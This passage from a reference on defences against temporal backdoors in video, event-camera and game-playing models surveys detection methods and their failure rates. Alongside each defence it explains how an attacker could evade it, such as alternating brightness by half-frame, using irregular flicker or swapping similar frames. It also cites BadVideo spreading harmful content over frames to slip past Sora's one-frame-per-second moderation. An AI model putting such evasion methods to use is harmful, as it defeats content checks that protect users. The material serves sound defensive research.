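At the strength Guo and colleagues used in training, a scene with an average blue value of 120 alternates between 120 and about 103 from frame to frame. Over 50 frames, the differences between paired frames add up to 25 × 16.8 = 420. If the averages of an ordinary clip varied randomly by about one brightness level, the same sum would typically be around 7. A flicker that a viewer can hardly see therefore produces a peak in the frequency spectrum about sixty times as high as the background. The brightness trigger of Bhalerao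 and colleagues would produce a peak at its own frequency.

This check would miss the frequency trigger almost entirely, because the light and dark parts of each stripe pattern cancel when the program averages the frame. It would also miss most motion triggers and a swap of two frames with similar colours. An attacker who knew about the check could evade it by brightening the left half of the picture and darkening the right half, then reversing them in the next frame. Averaging over smaller blocks would reveal that flicker, but a person walking through a block would then cause larger changes too. The attacker could also use an irregular rhythm, which spreads the flicker over many frequencies and avoids a single high peak.

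Ordinary lamps could cause false alarms. Many lamps on a 50 Hz supply flicker 100 times a second, which a camera recording 30 frames per second can record as a 10 Hz rhythm. Fast, regular actions can also cause false alarms. If someone in white jumps rope against a dark wall at 2.5 jumps per second and the system keeps five frames per second, the average colour may alternate from frame to frame, as it does with the trigger.

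A defender can check the training data for a flicker rhythm that is common in one class and rare in the others. This check would ignore lamps that appear in every class, but it would still flag a harmless lamp if all the clips of one action came from the same room. No published study appears to have measured how often this check finds a flicker backdoor or raises a false alarm.

### Changing the frames and comparing the answers

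A defender can also shuffle, drop or average the frames of a clip and run the model again. If the answer changes from "walking" to "climbing over the counter", the first answer may have depended on a temporal trigger.

Shuffling frames does not help against a pattern that is in every frame. *FeatureFool* (2025), which studies inputs designed to fool clean models, tested frame shuffling as a defence on 100 altered videos. More than 60% still fooled the classifier, because shuffling left the same disturbance in every frame. A static backdoor trigger should survive for the same reason. Shuffling also causes false alarms when the action depends on frame order. For example, a clip of someone pushing a box may look like pulling once it is shuffled.

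Averaging neighbouring frames alters the content less, but its effect on the trigger depends on how the trigger changes from frame to frame. *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection* (2026), a study of disturbances that protect videos from misuse by generative models, defines several such operations. The table shows how much of a regular flicker's strength remains after each of three of them, as calculated for this reference.

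| Operation | Two frames per cycle | Four frames per cycle | Eight frames per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average each frame with the next | 0% | 71% | 92% |
| Replace each frame with the average of the frames on either side | 100%, with bright and dark exchanged | 0% | 71% |
| Average five successive frames | 20% | 20% | 48% |

The first operation removes a two-frame flicker completely, but the second leaves it at full strength, so a defender would have to try several operations. Averaging does not remove the overall loss of blue in Guo and colleagues' trigger, so it would not help if their network had learned the yellowish tint instead of the rhythm.

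Removing the first three and last two frames of a 32-frame clip would be an easy check for the frequency trigger, unless the attacker had given the trigger's waves random phases.

A defender hardly needs the model to find frame-lag triggers. A program that subtracts each frame from the next will find exact copies, unless the attacker adds a little noise to them. Ordinary stutters and frame-rate conversions also produce copies, so a match is only a reason to look more closely.

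Dropping a few frames would not remove a nod that lasts a second, but it could remove the decisive moment of a punch or of someone dropping an object. The model's answer would then change even though the clip contained no trigger. To set a sensible threshold, a defender would have to measure how often the answer changes for ordinary fast actions.

### Comparing the picture with its motion

A system with separate networks for colour frames and optical flow can check whether their outputs agree. Zhao and colleagues' patch succeeded on 68.5% of triggered clips with the colour network and 15.2% with the flow network, so the two networks must have disagreed on at least 53.3% of the clips. The system could have flagged those clips for review. Zhao and colleagues instead averaged the two outputs, which makes less use of the disagreement, and more than half of the attacks still succeeded.

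Hammoud and colleagues suggest a similar precaution with sound. A buyer who pays someone else to train the video network can train the audio network in-house and combine the two sets of class scores.

The comparison would be less useful for triggers that also change the flow. Reversing a clip reverses its motion, and a nod or bend appears in both the picture and the flow, so the two networks might learn the same backdoor. The effect of flicker is harder to predict. Many flow algorithms assume that a point keeps its brightness as it moves, so a sudden change in brightness can produce false motion, which the flow network could learn to associate with the target class.

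The two networks may also give different labels to clean clips, which would cause false alarms. The colour network can distinguish a violin from a cello by its shape, while the flow network mainly receives the movement of the arm. A flickering lamp may create false motion, and a very fast action may move too far between frames for the flow algorithm to follow. Zhao and colleagues do not report how often their two networks gave different labels to clean clips, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

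### Defences designed for signals that unfold over time

No defence published from 2024 to 2026 seems designed for temporal backdoors in ordinary video recognition. *VideoPure* (2025) uses a diffusion model to clean videos before recognition, but it targets inputs that fool models without backdoors. *TimeGuard* (2026) presents a training method that resists backdoors in models that forecast time series, such as sensor readings, and describes defences in that field as largely unexplored.

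For event cameras, *Temporal Poisoning* includes a detector that needs no model. It calculates the share of a recording's events in each time bin, then measures how concentrated the events are, how much this profile differs from the average clean one and whether it has shifted in time. The researchers set the alarm thresholds from 2,000 clean recordings. With false alarms on 1% of clean recordings, the detector found every recording with concentrated or front-loaded events and 93% to 94% of the shifted ones.

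These are the best results of any defence against a timing trigger, but the researchers chose the measurements with their own three triggers in mind. They acknowledge that an attacker might keep those measurements unchanged, but they did not test such an attack. An attacker could try this by swapping two frames with similar numbers of events.

Another detector for spiking networks checks the membrane potentials in the last layer for a class that stands out. In *T-Backdoor*'s tests, it found most attacks on CIFAR10-DVS, three on N-MNIST and none on N-Caltech101. On N-Caltech101 it missed static triggers as well as timing triggers, so the difficulty was not specific to timing triggers.

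In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen and colleagues search directly for triggers that consist of many steps. For competitive games, their program explores possible sequences of an opponent's moves in a simulator and concentrates on those that most reduce the backdoored agent's reward. It needs no access to the agent's internal parameters. In a contest between simulated humanoids, it found triggers more than 99% of the time. When the program detects such a sequence during play, it plans a safer response. This raised the agent's win rate from 35% to 53%.

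A similar search might work for motion triggers in skeleton data, since a program can simulate a bend or a nod and check the model's output. A classifier has no reward to guide the search, so the program could look for movements that make the model assign many different actions to the same class. For ordinary video, the defender would also need to generate realistic footage of each movement.

Research on attacks against video generators includes some tests of detectors that consider several frames together. *BadVideo* (2025) describes an attack that spreads unwanted content over the frames of a generated video. It notes that OpenAI's Sora checked one frame per second for harmful content, which can miss something that appears only when frames are combined. It also reports that multimodal models performed poorly even when instructed to look for content distributed over time. In a test with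 50 clean and 50 backdoored videos, the detection rate was 18% for the backdoored videos and 22% for the clean ones, which is no better than guessing. The number of tokens and the processing time also rose quickly with the number of frames.

*BadAction* tested two detectors designed for image-generating diffusion models. When set to allow false alarms on 5% of clean samples, one found 50% of the backdoored samples and the other found 18%. Both did worse when the attacker combined the sequence of movement commands with another kind of input.
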